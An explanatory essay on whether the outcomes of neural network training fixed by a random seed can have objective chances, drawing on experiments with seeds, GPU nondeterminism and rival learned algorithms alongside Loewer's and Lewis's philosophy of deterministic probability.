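# Deterministic chance and the explanation of training outcomes fixed by a random seed

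## The seed and what it fixes in a training run

Deterministic chance is an objective probability, above 0 and below 1, of an outcome that the earlier state of the world and the laws of nature already settle. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether such probabilities exist. The familiar examples come from physics. An ice cube in warm water will very probably melt, although in classical mechanics the exact positions and momenta of the particles allow only one outcome. Neural network training is a newer example, and it is easier to inspect because the deterministic process is a computer program that its owner can rerun from the start.

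A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training starts from more or less arbitrary weights and changes them in many small steps, each of which makes the network's outputs fit some examples slightly better. Researchers who train the same network twice often get different results, and the two trained networks may differ in how they do the task as well as in how well they do it. Researchers may then say that a run "happened" to learn one algorithm and not another, though the randomness comes from a program doing arithmetic. Whether such a statement describes an objective chance, and whether it explains anything, depends on how much is already settled when a run begins.

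### From one integer to a trained network

A training program gets its random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, a routine that updates an internal state by a fixed rule and outputs numbers that pass statistical tests for randomness. The seed is the integer that sets the first state, so starting the generator twice from the same seed produces the same numbers in the same order. The recipe is everything else that specifies the training (the network architecture, data, optimiser, settings and code), and a run is one execution of a recipe with one seed. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, counts the seed as a setting that a researcher chooses before training, like the step size. He notes that, oddly for a setting, nobody has an intuitive account of why one seed should do better than another, so people try several.

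The seed first determines the initial weights. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model of 1.6 billion weights, trained from a single seed, 42, and published in enough detail for outsiders to check each step. Each initial weight is a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, cut off at two standard deviations. The random number generator computes draw number i directly from the pair (seed, i), so choosing 42 fixes every initial weight even before a machine has computed it.

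The seed also fixes the order of the data. Each training step updates the network's weights using a small batch of examples, so the same examples in a different order produce a different sequence of weights. In OPEN-1B, one generator picks the source of the next document (web pages, code, mathematics and so on), another shuffles the files of each source, and a third shuffles the documents within each file. The first starts from the seed alone, and the other two start from the seed together with constants such as the name of the source. The program then joins the documents end to end and slices them into windows of equal length. The seed and the collection of texts therefore determine the whole stream of 400 billion word fragments.

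Many recipes also use dropout, which sets the outputs of units picked by the random number generator to zero during training. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) compares the effect to training a large number of differently built networks in parallel. OPEN-1B has no dropout. In recipes that randomly flip and crop training images, the generator also picks the flips and crops.

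The pieces combine in a simple way. Write s for the seed and R for the recipe. The seed gives the initial weights w₀(s), and for each step t it gives a batch b_t(s) and a choice m_t(s) of units to silence. In the plainest form of training, the update is

w_{t+1} = w_t − η_t · g(w_t, b_t(s), m_t(s)),

where g is the gradient, the direction in which the error on that batch rises fastest, and η_t is the size of the step, which R specifies. (Most optimisers in use also carry running averages of past gradients, but they compute these from the same quantities.) Nothing on the right-hand side depends on anything except R and s. Substitute each step into the next, and the final weights come out as F_R(s), a function in the mathematician's sense, with one output for each input. In practice the only way to find out what F_R(42) is may be to run R with seed 42. That is a fact about the cost of knowing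 the value, and the value is no less definite for it.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, used separate seeds for the initial weights, the order of the data and the random alterations of images. With all three seeds fixed, repeated runs produced the same network every time. In *FoldAttention* (2026), three runs from scratch ended with bit-for-bit identical weights after 2,000 steps.

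### Where one seed gives two networks

The recipe and seed do not always determine the network, because computers store most numbers to a finite precision and round after each operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example. In single precision, (10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ equals 0 because the millionth is lost in rounding, whereas (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 10⁻⁶ keeps it. Graphics processors (GPUs), on which most training runs, split a long sum among many units. In the fast default mode, each unit adds its share to the total when it finishes, so the order varies between executions. Qiang and colleagues repeated one gradient computation ten times on identical inputs and found average maximum deviations of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ in one setting and 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ in another, compared with exactly zero when they enforced an order.

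Deviations of that size matter because training amplifies them. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small image classifier 100 times for each source of randomness, varying that source and holding the others fixed. One source was cuDNN, a library of GPU routines whose nondeterminism can be switched on or off but not controlled by a seed. They also tried the smallest change that the number format permits, one bit in one initial weight.

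| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Predictions on which two networks disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the data | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| GPU library only | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

With every seed fixed, rounding alone made the results vary about as much as a completely new set of initial weights did. In one pair of runs that differed by a single bit, accuracy after three passes through the data was 41.27% for one network and 30.85% for the other, though both finished near 90%. In linear models, which have no hidden layer, a one-bit change did not alter any test predictions.

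An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, trained an image classifier 50 times with one seed and 50 times with different seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.020 in the first group and 0.027 in the second, from which they conclude that nearly 74% of the standard deviation is nondeterministic. That calculation treats standard deviations as additive, which they are not. Variances add if the sources are independent and their effects additive, and on that assumption the share would be about 55%. But the assumption also looks wrong, because it implies that the four sources Summers and Dinneen varied would together give a standard deviation of about 0.47 points, and the measured figure was 0.26. It seems better to say only that any one source is enough to make results vary between runs, without assigning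 shares.

Both experiments used software that is now several years old, but newer software still uses nondeterministic routines by default. According to *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for the widely used training framework PyTorch, three of the four built-in implementations of attention (the operation that relates the words of a text to one another) compute their gradients nondeterministically unless the user asks otherwise. A single command makes the framework use deterministic routines where they exist and stop with an error where they do not. The loss of speed varies widely. Summers and Dinneen report a loss of about 15% for cuDNN, and Qiang and colleagues found that the deterministic mode of one attention routine could lose up to 37.9% of its throughput in the gradient computation. With the newer routine in *FoldAttention*, a whole training step of a one-billion-weight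 model took within 0.5% of the nondeterministic time. Large developers have begun to train deterministically. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the system that trained DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese language model, as deterministic from end to end.

Training runs with the same seed can also give different results on different machines. Donaghy and colleagues use "determinism" for getting the same result on the same machine in the same environment, and "reproducibility" for getting it bit for bit on different hardware. Reproducibility is harder, partly because the numbers a seed produces depend on the random number generator. CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs each have their own generator, so the same seed produces a different sequence on each. Even within one framework, different GPUs can produce matching numbers in some cases and not others. In tests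 for *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), five GPU models produced identical random numbers from the same seed for arrays of up to 40,960 entries, but at 40,961 entries one of them, an older model, produced different numbers.

Given the recipe, the seed, one version of the software, one kind of machine and an enforced order of arithmetic, training can produce exactly one network. From here on, "recipe" includes the last three conditions.

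### The run with seed 42

Suppose a network can do the task it is being trained for by either of two internal procedures, A or B. Researchers run recipe R with 1,000 different seeds, on one machine and with deterministic operations. The network learns A in 300 runs and B in the other 700. With seed 42 it learns A, and it will learn A every time they repeat that run.

Several facts here could be the explanandum, the philosophers' term for the fact to be explained, and it is easy to explain one while believing one has explained another. One candidate is that this run learned A. A complete record of the run would include the initial weights, every batch, every update, and the final weights in which an investigator finds A, and it would entail that outcome. OPEN-1B took 80,957 steps, each involving more than a billion weights. One can doubt whether a derivation too long for anyone to survey counts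 as an explanation, but the record would leave out nothing relevant to the outcome.

Why the run learned A rather than B is a contrastive question, and the complete record does not answer it by itself. Any run that learned B has an equally complete record, and neither record identifies the steps that made the difference. An answer has to cite a feature of seed 42's initial weights or batches that, if different, would have led the run to learn B. There may be a simple feature of this kind, such as a group of weights that began unusually large, or there may be no simple one. The one-bit experiments measured accuracy and predictions and did not test which algorithm a network learns, but they show that a difference far too small to describe in general terms can change the outcome.

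The remaining fact to explain is that about 30% of runs of R learn A. This is a fact about the recipe, not about seed 42, and its explanation will concern how large a share of the possible initial weights and data orders lead to A under R's updates. A researcher could understand this thoroughly without knowing what seed 42 does. Even a complete record of the seed 42 run would not show whether its result was common or rare.

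### Determinism, credence, frequency and chance

A system is deterministic if its complete state at one time, together with the laws, allows only one future. This definition applies almost literally to a training run in deterministic mode. The complete state consists of the weights, the optimiser's running averages, the internal states of the random number generators and the position in the data, and the code serves as the laws. This is why engineers can save a run to disk and resume it without changing the result.

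When engineers call a training run "nondeterministic", they mean something weaker than the failure of this condition. GPU units may finish in a different order from run to run, but the order presumably has physical causes, such as memory traffic or other activity on the machine. The recipe and the seed then don't settle the outcome, but a fuller description of the machine might, so getting two different networks from one seed is not evidence that the world is indeterministic.

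Credence is a person's degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it varies with evidence. Before anyone runs seed 1,001, a researcher who knows the earlier results might reasonably have credence 0.3 that the model will learn A. Once she sees the result, her credence will be close to 0 or 1, while a colleague who has not heard it stays at 0.3, and neither has made a mistake.

The actual frequency of A is its share of the runs that took place, 300 in 1,000. *Determinism and Chance* (Loewer 2001) distinguishes this from hypothetical frequency, the share that A would approach if the experiment went on forever. Seeds allow a third kind of frequency, between these two, because there are only finitely many of them. A 32-bit integer seed has 4,294,967,296 possible values, each with its own definite F_R(s), so an exact proportion of them leads to A. Nobody will ever count that proportion, but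 if the researchers chose their 1,000 seeds without regard to the outcome, it is within about three percentage points of 30%, by the usual statistical margin.

Chance is an objective probability of a particular outcome, one that does not depend on what anyone believes. According to Loewer, a philosopher of physics, chances should attach to single events, help to explain them, and guide belief. They should also be closely connected with frequencies but able to diverge from them, as when a fair coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses. Obeying the mathematics of probability is not enough to make a quantity a chance, since the areas of regions on a table top obey it too.

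The last requirement has a standard formulation in the Principal Principle, which the philosopher David Lewis put forward in 1980. Someone who knows that the chance of an outcome is x, and who has no inadmissible evidence about it, should believe in the outcome to degree x. Evidence is admissible if it bears on the outcome only by bearing on its chance. With C for a reasonable person's credence, ch for chance, O for the outcome and E for any admissible evidence, the formula that Loewer takes from Lewis amounts to this:

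C(O | ch(O) = x & E) = x.

The vertical bar means "on the supposition that". If the chance that a coin lands heads is 0.5, learning that it landed heads on the last three tosses should leave one's credence at 0.5. A witness's report of how the present toss came out should change one's credence, and is the standard case of inadmissible evidence.

Let O be the outcome that the run with seed 42 learns A, and suppose that its chance was 0.3. Loewer reports that truths about the past and about the laws count as admissible. When the run starts, the facts about the recipe, the seed and the condition of the machine are truths about the past, and together with the laws they entail O. Anyone who has all of these truths as evidence, and can follow the entailment, must believe O to degree 1. Under the Principal Principle, the same person should believe it to degree 0.3. So either the chance was not 0.3,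 or some of that evidence is inadmissible. Lewis held that in a deterministic world the only chances are 0 and 1. Loewer wants to keep the intermediate ones, arguing that they help explain why ice melts in statistical mechanics, and that a scientist's ignorance of where the particles are could not explain this.

This makes "30%" ambiguous. As a frequency, it is uncontroversial and is only the share of the 1,000 runs with that outcome. As a credence, it is how confident a researcher should be about a seed whose result she has not seen. But papers on variation between runs often use the language of chance. Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, treat the trained weights as a random variable and separate runs as independent draws from one distribution, and ask whether a setting made a real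 difference or the model just "got lucky". Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each. They observe that controlling the seed can make an experiment deterministic, "with some exceptions", but they still class the variation as aleatoric, meaning that it comes from inherently random effects, such as a coin flip, and not from a lack of knowledge.

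Strictly speaking, that classification is hard to defend for a deterministic run, since anyone who executes the recipe with a given seed removes all uncertainty about that seed's outcome. But it has some merit, because the spread across seeds does not shrink as people learn more. The spread also applies to new runs. Researchers expect roughly 300 of the next 1,000 networks to learn A, and a count of past runs alone would not justify that expectation. A figure that is independent of opinion and holds for new cases behaves much like a chance, which is why even people who know exactly how a seed works are tempted to read it as one.

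The readings give different probabilities for seed 42. A researcher who has seen the result has credence 1 that the run learned A, while the frequency of A among the 1,000 runs is 0.3. On Lewis's view, the chance before the run started that it would learn A was 1, but a defender of deterministic chance may put it near 0.3. The two could agree about the result of every seed and still disagree about that chance.

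## How often runs of one recipe learn different algorithms

The example of 300 runs in 1,000 learning A is made up. Real counts of this kind are rare because training is expensive, and researchers who compare models of different sizes usually train one network at each size. A few groups have trained tens or hundreds of networks from one recipe, and in some of their experiments the results form two clusters with little in between.

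### Runs that fall into two groups

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. A network should manage the extra digits if it has learned a general procedure for addition, but not if its method depends on the training lengths. The researchers trained networks of many sizes, with 200 seeds for each.

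At the smallest size, every run failed on the longer numbers. At many larger sizes, the runs split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group. The split appeared abruptly, at three layers when the researchers varied depth and at two attention heads (units that each perform attention separately) when they varied width. Beyond that point, the share of runs in the high-accuracy group grew gradually with size. Someone who trained only one network per size would probably have seen a sudden leap in accuracy at about the size where success became more common than failure. The frequency of success changes more regularly with size than the result of any single seed does, which is some reason to treat that frequency as a property of the recipe.

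The runs still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues measured the largest error on any single symbol of each answer, which changes continuously with the network's outputs. They checked this because the original scoring might have created the split. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was correct, so a small improvement per digit could turn failure into success.

They ran a similar experiment on counting, with 250 seeds per size, training on lengths up to 30 and testing on length 60. In one two-layer setting, about 25% of the runs failed. Over part of the range, wider networks had lower average accuracy because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. Seed 93 gave the sharpest jump with size and seed 205 the smoothest improvement, but the seed numbers have no significance, because the initial weights a seed produces at one size have no meaningful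 relation to those it produces at another.

A run that fails at addition may not have learned any definite rival algorithm. A grammar experiment in the same paper comes closer to a choice between A and B. The networks learned to turn English statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. Two rules fit every question in the training data. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The hierarchical rule, which is correct for English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. For "The dog who hasn't barked has slept", the hierarchical rule gives "Has the dog who hasn't barked slept?" and the linear rule gives "Hasn't the dog who barked has slept?" On a test of sentences where the rules give different questions, a network scores 100% if it follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it follows the linear rule.

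Zhao and colleagues trained 80 seeds in each setting. The training data also included statements to copy, and the researchers varied how many of these had a structure that favours the hierarchical rule. When 90% of them did, most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. Three-layer networks clustered around 70%, so they seem to have applied neither rule consistently. When 10% of the statements favoured the hierarchical rule, runs scored either 0% or between 80% and 100%. The mixture affected how many runs learned each rule, but some runs learned the linear rule even when all the statements favoured the hierarchical one.

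There is less evidence from larger language models, because training one from scratch 80 times would cost too much. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a published model with half a billion weights, gave its last attention layer and output layer new random weights, and continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, 80 such restarts split into two groups. One had accuracy near 0% and had not learned the answer format, while the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from random guessing. A model three times as large had no group near 0%. The runs of each model shared most of their starting weights, so runs trained entirely from scratch could vary either more or less than these did.

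Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, avoided this limitation by using Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published complete training runs from several seeds. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten initialisations of each. In one task, the model receives a count from 1 to 9 and then a second count that stops at 8, and it passes if it rates 9 as the most probable next symbol. At 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten runs of each size passed by the end of training. At smaller sizes, some runs passed and others never did. Runs of the same size began to pass at different points in training, and larger models passed earlier on average.

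The change inside a successful run was abrupt and coincided with the appearance of particular attention patterns, such as one that copies an earlier symbol. Baherwani and colleagues took the patterns from the first saved copy of a model that could do the task and inserted them into the copy saved just before. This gave the earlier copy most of the later one's ability, so a successful run seems to have acquired a definite mechanism. Some of the difference between seeds may still be in timing, because training stopped at step 143,000 and a run that had not learned the task by then might have learned it later. The frequency is therefore that of learning the task by that step, and a longer recipe might have a higher one.

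Seeds can also determine whether ordinary training works. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a 12-layer language model from eight seeds that changed only the initial weights and the order of the data. Five runs converged, with perplexities between 19.0 and 19.7 (perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better). The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. They were also worse at predicting the last word of a passage, and their early layers scored less than half as high as those of the successful runs on a measure of the variety of internal states. The three failed runs probably didn't learn a different algorithm in any useful sense. The mildest failure is closer in perplexity to the successful runs than to either of the other failures, and the three may have nothing in common except that training went badly.

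### Lucky seeds and noise in the test

A difference between two seeds' scores may come from the test rather than from what the networks learned. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times at each of four training lengths. After the longest training, the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on a test of 10,000 images. But when he split the test into two halves, runs that did well on one half hardly did better than average on the other. The top quarter of runs on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 points, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

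Jordan explains this by the way errors combine. Write ε_i for the share of runs that get image i wrong, and n for the number of images. If an error on one image has no bearing on whether the same network gets another image wrong, the variance of accuracy between runs is

(1/n²) Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i).

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured figure was 0.149. Jordan estimates that accuracy on the whole population of images from which the test set was drawn has a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. So a lucky seed was mostly one whose network did well on those particular test images.

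The networks still differed on individual images. Of the 60,000, 36.2% classified one particular image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly, and with so many runs these frequencies are very precise. The differences nearly cancel when averaged over thousands of images, so the seed matters a great deal to whether a network classifies certain images correctly but very little to its overall accuracy.

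Jordan found two exceptions, one when training was unstable and one when the test data differed in kind from the training data. He fine-tuned BERT-large, an older language model, 1,000 times on a small task and estimated that underlying accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.08 points across runs, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-base. For 1,000 classifiers trained on photographs, the standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches.

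Later results fit these exceptions fairly well. The addition and grammar networks split on problems their training data did not cover, and Oskin's three failures look like the result of unstable training. The Qwen experiment also shows that an overall average can hide a split in one ability. Across the 80 restarts, the training loss formed a single smooth cluster, while scores on exam questions formed two.

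*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) repeated the check with two test sets for a different property, whether one can prove that no small change to an input changes the network's answer. For networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the seeds' scores on the two test sets had a correlation of at least 96.6%. For another dataset, Mars Frost, the correlation was as low as 31.1%, so a seed's score on one test set was sometimes a poor guide to its score on the other. A single score per seed would not have revealed this difference, so it makes sense to test the same networks on fresh examples before counting how many seeds "learned" something.

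### When two outcomes are different algorithms

The two grammar rules are plainly different because they turn the same statement into different questions. It is harder to tell whether two networks learned different algorithms when they give the same answer to every input. The best-studied example is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. With 12 as the modulus, 10 + 3 = 1, as on a clock face. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small networks on addition with 59 as the modulus, which has only 59² = 3,481 possible problems. They described two algorithms among the networks with perfect accuracy.

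Both algorithms place each number t on a circle at the angle wt, where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number that training determines. They differ in how they combine the two points.

The Clock algorithm adds the angles. It multiplies the coordinates of the two points, using identities such as

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

and so obtains the point at the angle w(a + b). It then gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct remainder.

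The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points, which is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs of numbers with the same remainder have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle, and each answer has its own line. The network has to find the line nearest to the midpoint, much as one finds which slice of a pizza a piece of topping is on. For this it needs absolute values, which its ordinary layers compute easily, and no multiplication. The score of an answer c is then

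|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is a weakness when the two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet, and every answer scores close to 0. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of k. In one Pizza network, accuracy was 32.8% with a single circle and 91.4% with three circles together. The factor also helps investigators recognise the algorithm, because under Pizza the correct answer's score depends on the difference between a and b.

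How often networks learn Clock rather than Pizza depends on the architecture. Zhong and colleagues introduced a setting, the attention rate, that runs from 0 (the network gives both inputs the same fixed attention) to 1 (it learns its attention in the normal way). Clock dominated at high rates and Pizza at low ones, and the changeover came at a higher rate in wider networks. The researchers suggest that attention supplies the multiplication that Clock requires. But they picked a new attention rate at random for each run, so the results show how the recipe affects the algorithm, not how often different seeds of one recipe produce Clock. Away from the changeover, that frequency could be close to 0% or 100%.

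Many networks fitted neither description. Some seemed to use Clock on certain circles and Pizza on others. By the paper's criterion, only 34.31% of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% with two to four layers. Any count of Clock runs therefore depends on how one classifies mixtures and what one counts as a circle.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are two implementations of one abstract algorithm. The algorithm is modeled on the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that a number within a certain range can be identified from its remainders under several divisors that share no common factors. For example, several numbers between 0 and 34 leave 3 when divided by 5, and several leave 2 when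 divided by 7, but only 23 does both.

Because 59 is prime, the theorem cannot split the problem exactly, and the networks use an approximate method. For each k, a group of neurons responds to answers that are close together on the corresponding circle. Each circle orders the numbers differently, so an incorrect answer near the correct one on one circle is usually far from it on another. The number of circles required grows only as the logarithm of the modulus, and the number in trained networks grew the same way. McCracken and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, a standard method of exploring a graph, which programmers regard as one algorithm even when they implement it with different data structures.

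Largely the same group (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) then trained 703 networks of each of four architectures for *On the geometry and topology of representations*. The four included the architectures with fixed and with learned attention. The group compared the inputs to the first layer of neurons and found the fixed and learned versions almost indistinguishable. They also downloaded two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one labelled Clock and one Pizza, and found in both the flat disc that Pizza's midpoints produce. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

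This does not show that the networks are the same in every respect. Zhong and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how little the correct answer's score depends on a − b, and their two example networks scored 0.17 (Pizza) and 0.85 (Clock). The later comparison covers many more networks and seems the better guide to what the first layer computes. But whether the remaining differences make two algorithms or one depends partly on what we mean by "algorithm", so training networks from more seeds would not settle it.

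The probability of a training outcome depends on how specifically it is described. Zhong and colleagues' example of a Pizza network used circles with k equal to 17, 3 and 44. One can describe what that run learned as correct modular addition, the approximate remainder algorithm, Pizza, Pizza with those three circles, or one exact set of weights. Each description is more specific than the one before, so its probability can only be the same or lower. A modulus of 59 has 29 distinct circles, because k and 59 − k give mirror images, and hence 3,654 possible sets of three. If training always led to three Pizza circles and every set were equally probable, the outcome of this run would have a probability of 100% when described as "learned Pizza" and about 0.03% when described as Pizza with those three circles.

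A statement like "the run had a 30% chance of learning A" is incomplete unless it specifies which differences between networks matter. In the grammar experiment there is a natural choice, because the two rules produce different sentences. Clock and Pizza networks give the same answer to every input, and the right level of description depends on what the investigator wants to explain.

### What a few seeds can establish

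Even with an agreed definition of A, a small number of seeds says little about its frequency. Suppose that k of n runs learned A, that the researchers chose the seeds without regard to the results, and that the true share among all seeds is p. The probability that exactly i of n runs learn A is then

C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. The exact 95% interval leaves out a value of p if, with that value, a count of k or more would have a probability below 2.5%, or a count of k or fewer would. For 3 runs in 10 the limits are about 7% and 65%. If the true share were 7%, three or more successes would be a rare piece of luck, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would be about equally rare.

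| Runs that learned A | Exact 95% interval for the share of all seeds |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% |
| 300 of 1,000 | 27% to 33% |

Finding A in 3 runs of 10 is thus compatible with A being either rare or the usual result. Small samples also make recipes hard to compare. If one recipe leads to A in 3 runs of 10 and another in 7 of 10, Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.18, so a gap that large would not be very surprising even if both recipes led to A equally often.

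Several of the results above come from too few runs to estimate a failure rate precisely. Oskin's three failures in eight runs are compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 9% to 76%. The ten Pythia runs that all passed at 160 million weights don't exclude a failure rate of 30%. Eighty seeds give a much more precise estimate, but even if all 80 succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 4.5%.

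The calculation also assumes that the results did not influence how many runs the researchers made. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) describes an experiment in which they did. The researchers studied distillation, the training of a small model to imitate a larger one, and found that runs of the same recipe collapsed almost completely with some seeds and did well with others. They used three to six seeds per setting, with more for the comparisons they expected to be most informative and fewer for settings that already looked decisive. Stopping soon after a striking failure tends to make failures look more common than they are. The paper reports every seed and claims only that collapses occur, without estimating how often.

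After a single run that learns A, the interval for the true share of A extends from 2.5% to 100%. If the true share were 2.5%, one run would learn A with a probability of 2.5%, so a single success excludes only shares below that.

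## Chance as part of the best summary of the world

Suppose researchers knew that exactly 30% of all seeds lead to A under recipe R. It would still be an open question whether the run with seed 42 had, before it started, a 30% chance of learning A. Karl Popper and David Lewis held different views of chance, but both would have answered no. *Determinism and Chance* opens with their statements. Popper wrote that "objective physical probabilities are incompatible with determinism". Lewis denied that there are chances in deterministic worlds, and added that if our world somehow contains "deterministic enclaves", there are no chances in those either.

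A computer running a seeded program looks like such an enclave. Even if the physics of its chips is indeterministic, engineers design them so that the same instructions applied to the same numbers give the same result. The isolation is imperfect because a stray particle can flip a bit in memory, and the one-bit experiments of Summers and Dinneen show how much a single bit can matter in training. So on Lewis's view, the chance that seed 42 leads to A may be very slightly below 1. But that difference depends on the hardware's reliability and is unrelated to the 30%.

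### The paradox of deterministic probabilities

Neither Popper nor Lewis gave much of an argument that determinism rules out objective chance, so Loewer supplies one. Someone who knew the initial conditions and laws of a deterministic world, and could work out everything that followed from them, would have nothing left to learn. There seems to be no further fact for a probability statement to describe, so probabilities could only measure our ignorance of the initial conditions.

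The trouble is that physicists use probabilities in deterministic theories for purposes that ignorance cannot serve. Loewer's main example is classical statistical mechanics, in a formulation by the philosopher of physics David Albert. It has three postulates:

1. Particles obey Newton's laws of motion.
2. There is a uniform probability distribution over the possible exact states of the universe at its origin.
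3. The universe began in a special condition of low entropy (roughly, a highly ordered one).

For every history that Newton's laws allow, they also allow the same history in reverse. So some of the exact states that would look to us like an ice cube in warm water lead to a larger ice cube in warmer water. We never see this happen, and the usual explanation is that such states have a tiny probability under the uniform distribution.

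Loewer complains that a scientist's ignorance cannot explain why ice melts. He thinks the other half of the paradox, which concerns laws, may be more powerful. "Ice cubes in warm water melt" is a law, though not a fundamental one. People use it to predict what will happen and to say what would have happened, and its instances confirm it. It does not follow from the laws of motion alone, because they allow an ice cube in warm water not to melt. Whether it is a law depends on the probability distribution, and it seems incredible that anybody's degrees of belief could turn a generalisation into a law of nature. So if determinism leaves only subjective probabilities, as Popper and Lewis held, the generalisations that physicists derive with the help of those probabilities are not laws.

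Popper thought the explanatory success of statistical mechanics showed that the underlying dynamics were indeterministic. Loewer replies that the observed melting and mixing cannot show this, because some initial conditions would have produced all of it under deterministic laws. Quantum mechanics does not clearly remove the problem of reconciling chance with determinism. In Bohmian mechanics, one version of quantum mechanics, particles always have definite positions and move deterministically, but the theory still needs a probability distribution over their initial positions.

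The argument also applies to training, except for the puzzle about the direction of time, which does not arise because the update rule runs only one way. R's update rule is compatible with every run learning A, if nobody ever picks a seed that leads to B. So the update rule alone does not imply that most runs of R learn B, and anyone who expects this to hold for the next 1,000 runs is also relying on some weighting of the seeds.

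### Why the usual accounts of probability do not help

Loewer searches the standard accounts of probability for one that is objective and compatible with determinism. One of them treats probability as propensity, the strength of a situation's tendency to produce an outcome. If a deterministic law takes one state to another, that tendency has strength 1, so there can be no propensities between 0 and 1 in statistical mechanics or in the run with seed 42.

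Degrees of belief do no better, because a particular person's degrees of belief, even Boltzmann's, matter to science only if they are correct, and to be correct they must match some further probability. The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to avoid this by holding that logic requires equal degrees of belief in possibilities that one's information does not distinguish. Loewer objects that there are many ways to spread belief "equally" over a continuum of states. This is much less of a problem for seeds, because there are finitely many of them and equal weight for each is a definite rule. Loewer also objects that logic would require the same probabilities whatever the world was like, even if entropy always fell. This objection applies to seeds, since logic would require equal weights even if researchers only ever used the same three.

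Actual frequencies are facts about the world, but they cannot give probabilities for initial conditions, because the universe has only one. Frequencies in an infinite series of imaginary trials also fail, because the laws allow even an infinite series to settle at the wrong value. Some physicists instead use the share of time that a system would spend in a given condition in the long run. Loewer objects that even if a ball bouncing in a box would spend 20% of an infinite time in one region, that does not by itself give us any reason to expect it there, with probability 0.2, when we open the box.

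Goldstein and other defenders of Bohmian mechanics speak of "typical" initial conditions instead of probable ones. Loewer finds this notion unexplained. He thinks it is open to the same objections as Jaynes's equal degrees of belief, because typicality guides belief as a probability does and its defenders justify it in much the same way.

### Lewis's best system

Loewer's solution uses Lewis's account of chance but rejects his verdict on determinism. The account begins with laws, which Lewis defined by comparing deductive systems. Each system is a set of axioms together with everything they entail, and only systems whose theorems are all true are considered. A system with one trivial axiom is simple but uninformative, while a complete list of events is informative but far from simple. Lewis held that the laws of nature are the regularities that follow from the system that best balances simplicity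 and strength, meaning informativeness. Philosophers call this view Humean, after David Hume, because it holds that laws summarise what happens and do not make it happen.

Some systems include axioms that assign probabilities. We cannot yet judge whether these probabilities are true, because the account has not yet defined chance. But we can calculate how probable a system makes the actual course of events, which Lewis called the system's fit. The best system is the one that best balances simplicity, strength and fit, and chances are defined as the probabilities it assigns.

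Schwarz (2014) illustrates this in *Best System Approaches to Chance* with a world of ten events, 0111000011. A system on which the events are independent and 1 has probability 1/2 gives this sequence a probability of about 0.001. If 1 has probability 9/10 instead, the sequence has a probability of about 0.000006. Letting each event depend on the one before can give a better fit. If the probability of a 1 is 2/3 right after a 1 and 1/3 otherwise, the sequence has a probability of about 0.002, but the rule is more complicated, and for ten events the improvement hardly seems worth it.

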